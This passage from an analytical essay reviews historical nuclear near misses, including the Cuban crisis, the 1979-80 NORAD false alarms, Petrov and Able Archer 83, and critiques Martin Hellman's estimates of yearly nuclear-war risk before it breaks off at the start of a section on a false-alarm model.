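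Part of the gap may arise because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, while Dillon was estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange. If one war in ten between the superpowers would have become nuclear, Kennedy's odds imply a 3 to 5 percent chance of nuclear use, which is not so far from Bundy's one percent. War and nuclear war are easy to mix up. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016) begins with Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war and in the next sentence treats it as a risk of nuclear exchange.

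None of these men knew at the time about the nuclear torpedoes or the tactical warheads, so one in ten may be too low. Hellman thinks the estimates should be raised for this reason, and puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war in a crisis like that of 1962 at more than 10 percent. But the men also did not know that Khrushchev had told colleagues by 25 October that he was ready to remove the missiles, which is a reason to lower the estimates. Hellman adds that some participants had motives to play the danger down and others to exaggerate it.

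### False alarms

A false alarm can make a government fear attack even in peacetime, as both governments did during the Cuban crisis. The American system dealt with alarms in stages, so we can see how far each one went. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers held a Missile Display Conference whenever sensors picked up something that might be a missile, which happened 1,500 to 2,000 times a year in 1979 and 1980. Fewer than 100 of those events a year looked like a possible threat to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior commanders and could send airborne command posts into the air. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but as of 1980 nobody had called one.

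Four alarms reached the middle level between October 1979 and June 1980. In the first, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a missile launched from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive. The March 1980 alarm came from real missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

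The other two were more serious. On 9 November 1979, a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. According to the National Security Archive, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. Missile crews received a preliminary warning and bomber crews went to their planes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the radars and satellites detected nothing, and the officers canceled the alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some people doubted the warning from the start because tensions with Moscow were low. They might have been more willing to believe it during a crisis, although the radars would still have shown nothing.

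In late May 1980 a 47-cent computer chip began inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that NORAD sent continuously to the other command centers to check that the lines worked. The messages normally reported zero missiles. On 28 May screens at two command centers showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds, but nobody called a conference. The first serious alarm came on 3 June. Podvig reconstructs it from documents that disagree on some of the times.

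| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, show 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screens show 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | Pentagon screens show 200 submarine-launched missiles |
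| 2:39 | A Pentagon duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:49 | The officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

At 2:49, the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, even though NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier. A Senate report says that every command post agreed the data were false, and that the officer raised the level to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for the conference at all. On either account, the alarm moved up a level without anyone becoming more convinced it was real. This is a problem for using the level an alarm reached as a measure of how close it came to war, as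 the model of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler partly does.

Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, even though officers now had good reason to distrust the screens. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that this alarm did not reach the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. In both cases independent sensors stopped the process well before it reached the president. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown nevertheless told President Carter to expect more false alerts and said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

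The Soviet Union had its own alarm on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a low angle to keep sunlight reflected from the earth out of their sensors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up almost perfectly that night. High clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensors, and the computer identified the flashes as missile launches. It reported one launch and then four more.

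Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), the General Staff accepted this at once. The alarm may already have reached the General Staff automatically, and Petrov had no authority to launch. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning, and ground radars would have detected no missiles. Soviet plans at the time were mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so even if commanders had believed the warning, they would most likely have issued a preparatory order rather than launched.

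Petrov made the right decision under great pressure, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done with a confirmed warning. But the incident stopped early, with several barriers still in place. Forden and colleagues call it "all but disastrous", which seems too strong if those barriers were as reliable as they seem.

On 25 January 1995 a false alarm apparently reached a head of state. Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar crew thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that during the alarm he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his commanders, for the first time.

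Baum and colleagues write that this incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons". If the briefcase was activated as Yeltsin described, the incident reached a stage that no American alarm in 1979 or 1980 did. But his word is the main evidence, and he had reasons to look firmly in command. A single rocket during a period of good relations would also have been a poor reason to start a war, and no public evidence shows that he considered a launch.

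### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an imaginary war. Many histories call it the most dangerous moment since the Cuban missile crisis, because they hold that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

Most of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to nuclear war had begun. He also linked this fear to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack. A White House advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with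 the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

Miles tested this account in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the script beforehand and reported that the nuclear phase served the purposes of the exercise. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in barely more than a page. RYaN was still a research project, and its staff did not settle their final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, discussed domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. It had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, so it presumably would have held another if it had feared a nuclear attack.

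Miles also reports that the Soviet bloc's alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the simulated use of nuclear weapons. If Soviet commanders thought the exercise was hiding a first strike, they would have had the most reason to stay on alert that day. The timing is probably the best single piece of evidence against the war scare.

The alert was real, though. Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, saw signs of it and advised against raising American readiness. In his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), he cited an intercept report that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that if he had known this in November 1983, he was not sure what he would have advised. This evidence does not depend on Gordievsky. After the addendum was released, Miles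 replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that nothing proves crews loaded live weapons.

Miles's argument about the Soviet leadership is the more convincing one, although the KGB's archives remain closed and retired Soviet generals have reasons to remember being calm. Perroots's evidence supports a narrower worry, that air units on both sides could have reacted to each other's preparations. His restraint kept that from starting. If the American forces had gone on alert too, nuclear use would still have required many further decisions.

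### Ukraine in 2022 and India and Pakistan in 2025

In the autumn of 2022, as Ukrainian forces retook territory, American officials feared that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said publicly in 2024 that the risk had been real. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that the White House at one point put the chance at 50 percent, based on new intelligence. Hellman reports that even before that autumn, former defense secretary William Perry thought the risk of nuclear use was higher than during the Cuban crisis.

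Russian leaders made threats, but American officials said at the time that they saw no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons. The public evidence therefore covers Russia's intentions, as American intelligence understood them, but no physical preparations. It is also unclear what prevented use, if Russia seriously considered it. Washington warned Moscow of severe consequences, China and India publicly opposed nuclear use, and in November Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson in good order, avoiding the collapse American officials most feared. A 50 percent estimate made with secret intelligence deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it, and Russia's deliberations may stay secret for decades.

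In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistani officials said that the body in charge of nuclear weapons would meet, but the defense minister then denied that a meeting was planned. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Two nuclear-armed states had fought directly, as they had at Kargil in 1999, and at least one may have been sending a nuclear signal. There is no public evidence that either moved a warhead.

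### Luck or prudence

Historians who agree on most of these facts still disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, argues that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It argues that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgment, often disobeying protocol. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejects this view. His *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and rates them from not so close to very distant. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful.

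How close Petrov's false alarm came to nuclear war depends largely on how other officers would have responded. If another officer would probably have confirmed the attack, and his superiors would have believed the report, the world was lucky that Petrov was on duty. If most officers would have doubted an attack of only five missiles, his judgment was one of the system's normal safeguards, even though no manual required it.

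American forces also hunted the submarines B-36 and B-130 until they surfaced. Arkhipov was on neither boat, and neither captain fired. This slightly supports Tertrais, but two captains are a very small sample, and the pursuit may have frightened the B-59's crew more.

Other events of the same years count against him. Soviet officers shot down Anderson's plane without permission from Moscow. In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the KGB's head of foreign intelligence later said that everything had pointed to a spy plane. Careful people did sometimes kill because they misread a situation. These cases show that prudence can fail in a crisis, but they don't show that a nuclear launch was likely, because launching nuclear weapons takes more people and more checks, and everyone involved knows that the stakes are far higher.

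Lewis and colleagues are right that people stepped in where formal procedures had failed, but their evidence doesn't show that nuclear war would have followed if they hadn't. Tertrais is probably right that most incidents stopped far from a launch, but the few exceptions could account for almost all the danger, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 looks like one of them.

### Sixty incidents without a rating

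Baum and colleagues compiled what may be the largest dataset of such events, with 60 entries, including the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War. They sort the possible paths to nuclear war into 14 scenarios. Six begin with a state that feels threatened but knows it is not under nuclear attack. The threat can come from a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without war, and in each case the escalation can be intentional or inadvertent. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. A faulty computer, a military exercise or a scientific rocket might cause this belief. So might a real nuclear explosion, if a government mistook an accident or a terrorist bomb for an enemy strike.

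One episode can belong to several scenarios. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American invasion could have led to deliberate nuclear use, and warning crews separately mistook a satellite for a missile heading for Florida. Counting the crisis as one near miss obscures these different paths to nuclear war, but counting each path separately can make a single dangerous month look like a series of independent failures.

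Baum and colleagues did not rate how close each incident came. They write that closeness is "a matter of subtle historical interpretation" on which experts disagree, and cite Lewis and Tertrais as the example. They also thought any probabilities they derived at that stage would involve a lot of guesswork and probably be quite wrong.

Their account of how wars start helps explain why it is hard to judge how close an incident came to nuclear use. At any moment a state has some inclination to use nuclear weapons and some threshold which that inclination would have to cross, and an outsider can observe neither. An incident may greatly increase a leader's fear and still leave the inclination far below the threshold, while one that looks calm may happen when the threshold is unusually low. The B-59 case is more complicated because the captain may have crossed his own threshold, but he could not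 act alone, and the crew as a whole did not cross theirs.

Their restraint is sensible, but it means that the total of 60 does not measure danger. The total depends heavily on which incidents qualify. *Nuclear close calls*, an online encyclopedia article, includes any incident that might have led to a nuclear explosion, and a list made by that standard could be very long.

### What secrecy hides and memory adds

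The lists are also incomplete. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 claims that an American torpedo narrowly missed the B-36, but it does not mention the incident on the B-59, which first appeared in print in 1995. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false data caused by its own computers and communication lines, though it later told Senate investigators that such errors occurred two or three times a year. Semi-official Russian accounts briefly mention that the Soviet Union also had a training-tape accident in the 1970s. Most of the well-documented false alarms are American, probably more because the American government releases more documents than because its equipment failed more often.

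Officials can withhold documents that they have already released. The National Security Archive reports that officials have censored a 15-page appendix on Able Archer that includes already declassified records, such as Perroots's memo.

Closed archives can also hold evidence that an alarming story is wrong, as Miles found in Prague and Berlin, so their closure doesn't mean that the true danger must be higher than the known one. He notes that historians who used Eastern archives reached much calmer conclusions about Able Archer than those who relied on Western ones. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) points out that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate, and that Khrushchev probably never banged his shoe on the table at the United Nations.

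People who tell these stories often have something to gain. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a senior officer of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, accused Gordievsky of inventing the war scare to improve his standing in the West, but Akhromeev had his own staff's reputation to protect. Arkhipov regarded the first press report about the B-59 as part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces, which may be why he said so little about his own part. Disarmament campaigners have reason to prefer the more frightening version of an incident, and officials responsible for the weapons the milder one.

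Honest recollections can also be mistaken. Robert Gates, a later CIA director and defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) connects this call with the training tape alarm of 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and Odom listened in on the conference about it. Anyone compiling a list from both sources could easily count one phone call as two near misses.

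## Hellman's estimate from crises

Hellman relies mainly on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which avoids much of the disagreement over which incidents count as near misses. He published his first estimate in a magazine for engineers in 2008, after searching the literature and finding no study of how often nuclear deterrence can be expected to fail. By 2020 he had replaced that estimate with a simpler argument that puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year.

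### Four steps from a provocation to a war

The 2008 estimate uses probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers calculate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the smaller failures that lead to it. Working alone, Hellman could not cover every route to nuclear war, so he analyzed only crises over Cuba. His later Stanford University handout for students, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation in four steps.

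The first step is an initiating event, something that could set off a crisis. Hellman counts three between 1960 and 2010, a rate of 6 percent a year. The United States began placing missiles in Turkey in 1961. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened a naval blockade of Cuba to stop arms from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The blockade would have broken a promise that helped end the 1962 crisis. In the 2000s the United States planned a missile defense system in Eastern Europe, and in 2008 some Russian officers threatened to respond by basing bombers in Cuba.

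Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so Hellman puts the chance of the second step at one third. He considered lowering this figure because governments might have learned from 1962. He kept it because they later provoked each other over Cuba twice more, which suggested that they had not learned much.

Hellman put the probability of the third step, from a crisis to nuclear use, at 10 to 50 percent. He based this range on estimates by participants in the 1962 crisis, which ran from Bundy's 1 percent to Kennedy's even odds. He discounted the low estimates because the Americans had not known about the Soviet torpedoes and battlefield weapons. He also chose 10 to 50 percent for the fourth step, from nuclear use to full-scale war. He suspected that Kennedy had meant full-scale war, which would make this step unnecessary, but he included it to avoid seeming alarmist.

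| Step | Hellman's estimate | Yearly risk up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 3 in 50 years | 6% |
| Major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Nuclear use | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

A modern nuclear power plant has less than one chance in a million of a catastrophic failure each year. In a short article in May 2008, Hellman used this figure to compare the risk from deterrence to the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

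Two later accounts give his numbers differently. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman recalls the range for nuclear use as 1 to 50 percent. This is probably a slip, since it would make the final range start at 0.002 percent instead of the 0.02 percent he published in 2008. Scouras gives the yearly risk of nuclear use as between 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the second figure should apparently be 1 in 100.

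### One crisis in fifty years

An obvious objection is that Hellman chose the three initiating events with hindsight. Someone else might list ten provocations over Cuba, or only one. But the number of events cancels out of the calculation:

$$\frac{3}{50}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{50}.$$

With ten events, the first factor would rise to 20 percent a year, the second would fall to one tenth, and their product would still be 2 percent a year. In 2021 Hellman merged the two steps into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

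The more serious problem is that this rate comes from a single crisis. If major crises follow a Poisson process, observing one in 50 years gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the average rate that runs from one in 2,000 years to one in nine years. Hellman allows for a much narrower range, from one in 100 years to one in 25 years.

Hindsight also affects the choice of Cuba, which Hellman picked because the gravest crisis had happened there. He calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other place where a crisis could start. But by his own count, the whole world had only one crisis of that severity in the period, so one in 50 years is a worldwide rate. Including other places would add only lesser crises to the total, unless there is some evidence that crises like 1962 are more frequent.

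The result is also a lower bound only if the factors Hellman included are not too high. If Bundy was right about the chance of escalation, the risk from crises like the Cuban missile crisis could be as low as 0.002 percent a year, a tenth of the bottom of Hellman's range. The range is better treated as an estimate for one route to war, which could be too high or too low.

*IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, asked the nuclear engineer J. Wesley Hines to review the calculation in 2008. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, Hines found the approach justified and the reasons for the numbers logical, but thought people could argue with the numbers themselves. Robert Charette, a risk consultant, agreed and added that Hellman should also have examined the other side of the risk equation. This matters for policy because a high risk from deterrence does not by itself show that an alternative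 is safer.

### Ruling out ten percent and a tenth of a percent

In his newer argument, which needs no chain of steps, Hellman aims only to find the nearest power of ten for the risk. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to a National Academies study, he credits Scouras with suggesting that a rough estimate was more suitable at this stage.

Hellman begins with two extreme values. A risk of 1 percent a day would make nuclear war 97 percent likely within a year. A risk of one in a million a year would mean deterrence could work for about a million years, which he considers far too optimistic given the near misses. He then narrows the range until he can no longer easily dismiss either limit, at 10 percent and 0.1 percent a year. That leaves 1 percent a year, meaning anything from about 0.3 to 3 percent.

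Hellman bases his upper limit on the years without a nuclear war. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of going 60 years without one would be less than one in 500. His 2022 report gives one in 400 because it uses the Poisson formula, and his 2021 chapter gives roughly one in 1,000 because it counts 66 years. He does not treat these odds as proof that the risk is lower. He writes that surviving such odds would be rare but not "miraculous", and that a former senior defense official told him 10 percent could not be ruled out.

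Hellman bases the lower limit on near misses. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, the world could continue its present policies for about 1,000 years before it should expect a nuclear war. At a rate of one crisis like that of 1962 every 66 years, it would go through about fifteen such crises in that time. Other versions of Hellman's argument give about ten, or ten to twenty. He thinks it imprudent to expect civilization to survive that many.

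Hellman uses the 1,000-year period only to make a small yearly risk easier to picture, much as a driver can travel at 60 miles an hour without planning to drive for an hour. So our inability to predict the next 1,000 years is not a good objection to his argument.

The weakest part of Hellman's estimate is the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war. If that chance is 10 percent, the probability of at least one nuclear war in fifteen crises is $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79 percent. If it is Bundy's 1 percent, the probability is only 14 percent, so surviving all fifteen would be the likely outcome.

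Even a 79 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in 1,000 years does not rule out a risk of 0.1 percent a year. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance over the same period is 63 percent, so anyone who accepts this risk should expect a war at some point in that time. Fifteen crises with a 10 percent chance each would cause an average of 1.5 wars in 1,000 years, which is 0.15 percent a year. Hellman's final range excludes everything below 0.3 percent a year, which would require an average of at least three wars from the fifteen crises, or at least a 20 percent chance of war in each.

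Hellman calculates that a risk of 3 percent a year, the upper end of the range, would still leave a 13 percent chance of 66 years without a nuclear war, so the record does not exclude somewhat higher values either. His two arguments make 10 percent very unlikely, and 0.01 percent hard to believe for anyone who thinks crises like the one in 1962 are dangerous, but they do not narrow the risk to between 0.3 and 3 percent.

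Hellman has also informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and the vast majority agreed that 10 percent seems too high and 0.1 percent too low. William Perry, a former secretary of defense with a doctorate in mathematics, accepts the 1 percent estimate. His agreement deserves more weight than the poll, since most people have no special knowledge of how crises escalate. According to Vice, Hellman already preferred 1 percent in the 2008 study, though with less support, so the newer argument is a second defense of the same figure.

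### How much the lesser crises have to add

Crises like 1962 alone can't easily produce a risk of 1 percent a year. One such crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5 percent a year. If 10 to 50 percent of such crises end in nuclear war, the yearly risk is 0.15 to 0.76 percent. For the risk to reach 1 percent, two thirds of them would have to end in nuclear war, more than Kennedy's highest estimate.

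The rest has to come from less serious events. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a published exchange with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, Hellman expects about 100 lesser crises in 1,000 years, or one a decade. His examples are the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, and the conflict in Ukraine that began in 2014. The table shows how dangerous each lesser crisis would have to be for the total to reach 0.3 or 1 percent a year, if nothing else contributed.

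| Chance of war in a major crisis | Yearly risk from major crises | Chance needed per lesser crisis for 0.3% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 0.45% | none | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.76% | none | 2.4% |

The first row doesn't work as a defense of Hellman's range, because it would make the lesser crises more dangerous than the major ones. With a 10 percent chance of war in a major crisis, a total of 1 percent requires each lesser crisis to be almost as dangerous as 1962, but Hellman says no other Cold War incident on his list came close to that level. A total of 0.3 percent requires only a 1.5 percent chance of war in each lesser crisis, which is easier to accept, and false alarms could account for some of it. The evidence from crises therefore supports the bottom of Hellman's range better than the middle, unless crises like 1962 are much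 more likely than 10 percent to end in nuclear war.

Counting more crises as major does not necessarily raise the estimated risk. Hellman notes that some people would put the Berlin crisis of 1961 in the same class as Cuba. Including it would double the frequency of major crises, but it would also lower their average danger if Berlin was less dangerous than Cuba.

### Evidence about steps that nobody has completed

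Most of the remaining disagreement is about escalation. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman suggests ways to estimate its probability from how people behaved in actual incidents. For the Soviet submarine B-59, he considers about 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the nuclear torpedo would be used. He gets this figure by assuming that two officers had to agree and that each had an independent 50 percent chance of saying yes.

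Hellman treats a 1999 dispute at Pristina airport in Kosovo similarly. The American general Wesley Clark gave an order that his British subordinate, Mike Jackson, thought could lead to combat with Russian troops. Jackson refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first guess for the chance that another officer in Jackson's place would have obeyed.

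These figures show how to break the problem into smaller questions, but they are based on very little data. Two generals are too small a sample to show much about what others would have done. Two officers in the same overheated submarine, hearing the same explosions, would also be unlikely to decide independently. Hellman presents the numbers as rough starting points and suggests asking what fraction of NATO officers at Jackson's rank would have carried out the order. That question would be an improvement because people could at least try to answer it.

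War games could provide evidence about later steps. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, a conventional war grew into a nuclear exchange with half a billion simulated deaths. In 2018 the head of the US nuclear forces described another game that ended in global nuclear war. But we can't estimate how often games end this way unless we also know how many ended without nuclear use. Hellman asks the government to declassify more results, which would help. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may escalate more readily than real leaders would.

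Another objection is that a crisis in 1962 is weak evidence about the present risk. In the Stanford University handout, Hellman replies that his three initiating events began about twenty years apart and that one of them came after the Cold War. He grants that modern weapons have better safeguards against unauthorized use, but expects commanders to press to have them removed in a crisis. For example, he cites Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, who recalled that in the 1970s the Air Force had set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to a code of eight zeros.

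Hellman also argues that a modern president might have less time to decide. Kennedy had almost a week to think before the public learned of the missiles in Cuba, partly because newspapers agreed to hold the story. George Ball, one of Kennedy's advisers, later said that they would almost certainly have chosen wrongly if they had decided within 48 hours. These are good reasons not to assume that crises have become safer, but they do not show that the chance of escalation is the same as in 1962, and Hellman offers no way to measure the change.

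### Whether to use numbers at all

Cerf agrees with Hellman that the risk is unacceptable but thinks people do not need a number to see that. He finds that mathematical arguments confuse many people, and worries that advocates can twist estimates to support whatever they already want. He prefers an image that Hellman invented, in which a man wearing a vest of explosives sits down next to you. The man explains that he is not a suicide bomber, because the buttons that detonate the vest are in the White House and in Moscow, but you would still get away as fast as you could.

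Hellman argues that words alone cannot settle the disagreement between Schlesinger and McNamara. If both sides have to state a yearly risk and an acceptable limit, others can see where they differ and check their reasons. He also asks whether anyone can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose risk of failure is totally unknown.

Cerf is probably right about persuasion, but his position is less useful for choosing a policy. He considers any risk of a global nuclear exchange above zero unacceptable, yet every policy carries some risk, including disarmament if states could cheat or rearm. In his comments to the National Academies, Hellman says that a change in nuclear policy might be dangerous if the present risk were one in a million a year and highly desirable if it were 1 percent. Choosing a policy therefore requires an estimate of the risk, which the image of a man in an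 explosive vest does not provide.

Hellman also argues that his conclusion would hold even if his estimate were badly wrong. In the handout he says that nuclear strategy is at least 1,000 times as risky as living next to a nuclear plant, so an estimate 100 times lower would still leave it ten times as risky. But at the bottom of his 2008 range, which is equivalent to 200 plants, the same correction would leave it only twice as risky. The comparison also assumes that the risk from one plant is the most we should accept, which is a value judgment.

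Scouras raises more technical doubts in *Reflections*. He writes that probabilistic risk assessment has worked mainly for engineered systems such as reactors and the space shuttle, and is much less developed for problems in which people adapt to one another and analysts can't list every possible decision in advance. He notes that a National Academy of Sciences report found one ambitious attempt to apply it to such a problem, the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment, fundamentally flawed.

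He adds that experts, even statisticians, are often poor at estimating probabilities and tend to understate their uncertainty, and that brief training seems to help little. He also warns analysts against acting as their own experts. Hellman did this in his 2008 estimate, choosing the escalation ranges himself after reading what the participants had said. Hellman has since recommended that several experts supply full probability distributions.

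Scouras is also suspicious of projections over a decade or more, because the world changes too quickly. If he is right, a figure of 1 percent a year may be useful for current policy but is less useful for estimating the lifetime risk of a child born today.

Still, he does not reject the method, which he thinks is "not (yet) ready for prime time" but has real potential. Even without probabilities, it makes analysts define the outcome they fear and trace the paths that lead to it. He argues that even a very wide range of honest expert estimates would be useful, because it would undermine the common belief that the risk is certainly low. This seems to be the best case for Hellman's work, which gives good reason to doubt that the risk is negligible even though it cannot establish 1 percent.

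In *How risky is nuclear optimism?* (2011), Hellman proposed that Congress ask the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a risk analysis of deterrence. Congress later used the defense act for fiscal year 2020 to order a study of nuclear risk. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), cites work on expert judgment and game theory, along with the false-alarm model of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler.

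### The revision for Ukraine

In October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman raised his estimate. He compares the usual risk of 1 percent a year to the world playing Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, about once every fifteen years. While the war lasted, he wrote, the world was pulling the trigger about once a year. That implies a yearly risk of one in six, or about 17 percent.

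The new figure is consistent with his claim that 10 percent is too high, because that claim was about the average over many decades. But the reasons he gives are mostly the opinions of other experts. One of these, Perry's comparison with the Cuban missile crisis, was about the use of a single weapon, whereas Hellman's estimate is for a major nuclear war.

Hellman connects the two by pointing to how the United States might respond. Scott Sagan said that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, he would advocate conventional American attacks on Russian forces, and the retired general David Petraeus suggested something similar. Hellman thinks Russia would almost surely retaliate. Even so, if at most half of nuclear uses escalate to full-scale war, as he assumed in 2008, a 17 percent risk of full-scale war requires at least a 33 percent risk of nuclear use each year.

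That is a very high figure, though below the 50 percent that the White House reportedly feared at one point in 2022. The absence of nuclear use so far is only weak evidence against it, because even at a risk of one in six a year, there is a 48 percent chance of getting through four years of war without a major nuclear exchange.

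## The false-alarm model of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

Hellman had only one major crisis to count. False alarms are much more common, and there are public figures for American ones from 1977 to 1983, so an estimate based on them can start from measured frequencies. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modeled how a false alarm could pass through a warning system and lead a leader to order a launch, and estimated how often that might happen. Their model covers the United States and Russia and excludes deliberate attacks, unauthorized launches and accidental explosions.

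### From a sensor to the president

One source for the alarm counts is Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis that also describes how the American warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Sunlight on a cloud could trigger a false alarm from a satellite, but was unlikely to trigger one from a radar at the same moment.

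Each of the three levels of conference requires stronger evidence than the one before. A report from one type of sensor is enough for a Missile Display Conference, but a Threat Assessment Conference requires confirmation by a second type. A Missile Attack Conference, in which the president is asked whether to launch, also requires the commander of NORAD to have high confidence that the attack is real. These rules were not always followed in practice. The false alarm on 3 June 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference even though no sensor had detected a missile.

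The president has until the last moment when an order could still launch American missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. Marsh calculates that an attack with land-based missiles, which take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, would leave the president 14 to 21 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine off the coast would arrive in 9 to 12 minutes, leaving three minutes at most and possibly none.

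Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that in calm periods the two countries wait for evidence from both satellites and radars, a policy known as launch under attack. They assume that in a crisis evidence from one type of sensor is enough, a policy called launch on warning. This saves several minutes but lets more errors through. Their online *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives these decision times, in minutes, with the most likely value first and the range in brackets.

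| Country and apparent attack | Calm period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, land-based missiles | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Russia, submarine missiles | about 0 (0–1) | about 0 (0–1) |
| United States, land-based missiles | 15 (8–22.5) | 20 (15–25.5) |
| United States, submarine missiles | about 0 (0–2.5) | 3 (0–5.5) |

Officers may also interpret an alarm differently in a crisis. The supplement quotes Bruce Blair as writing that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of them justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Officers might even treat a sensor that stopped working as a sign of sabotage.

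### The fault tree

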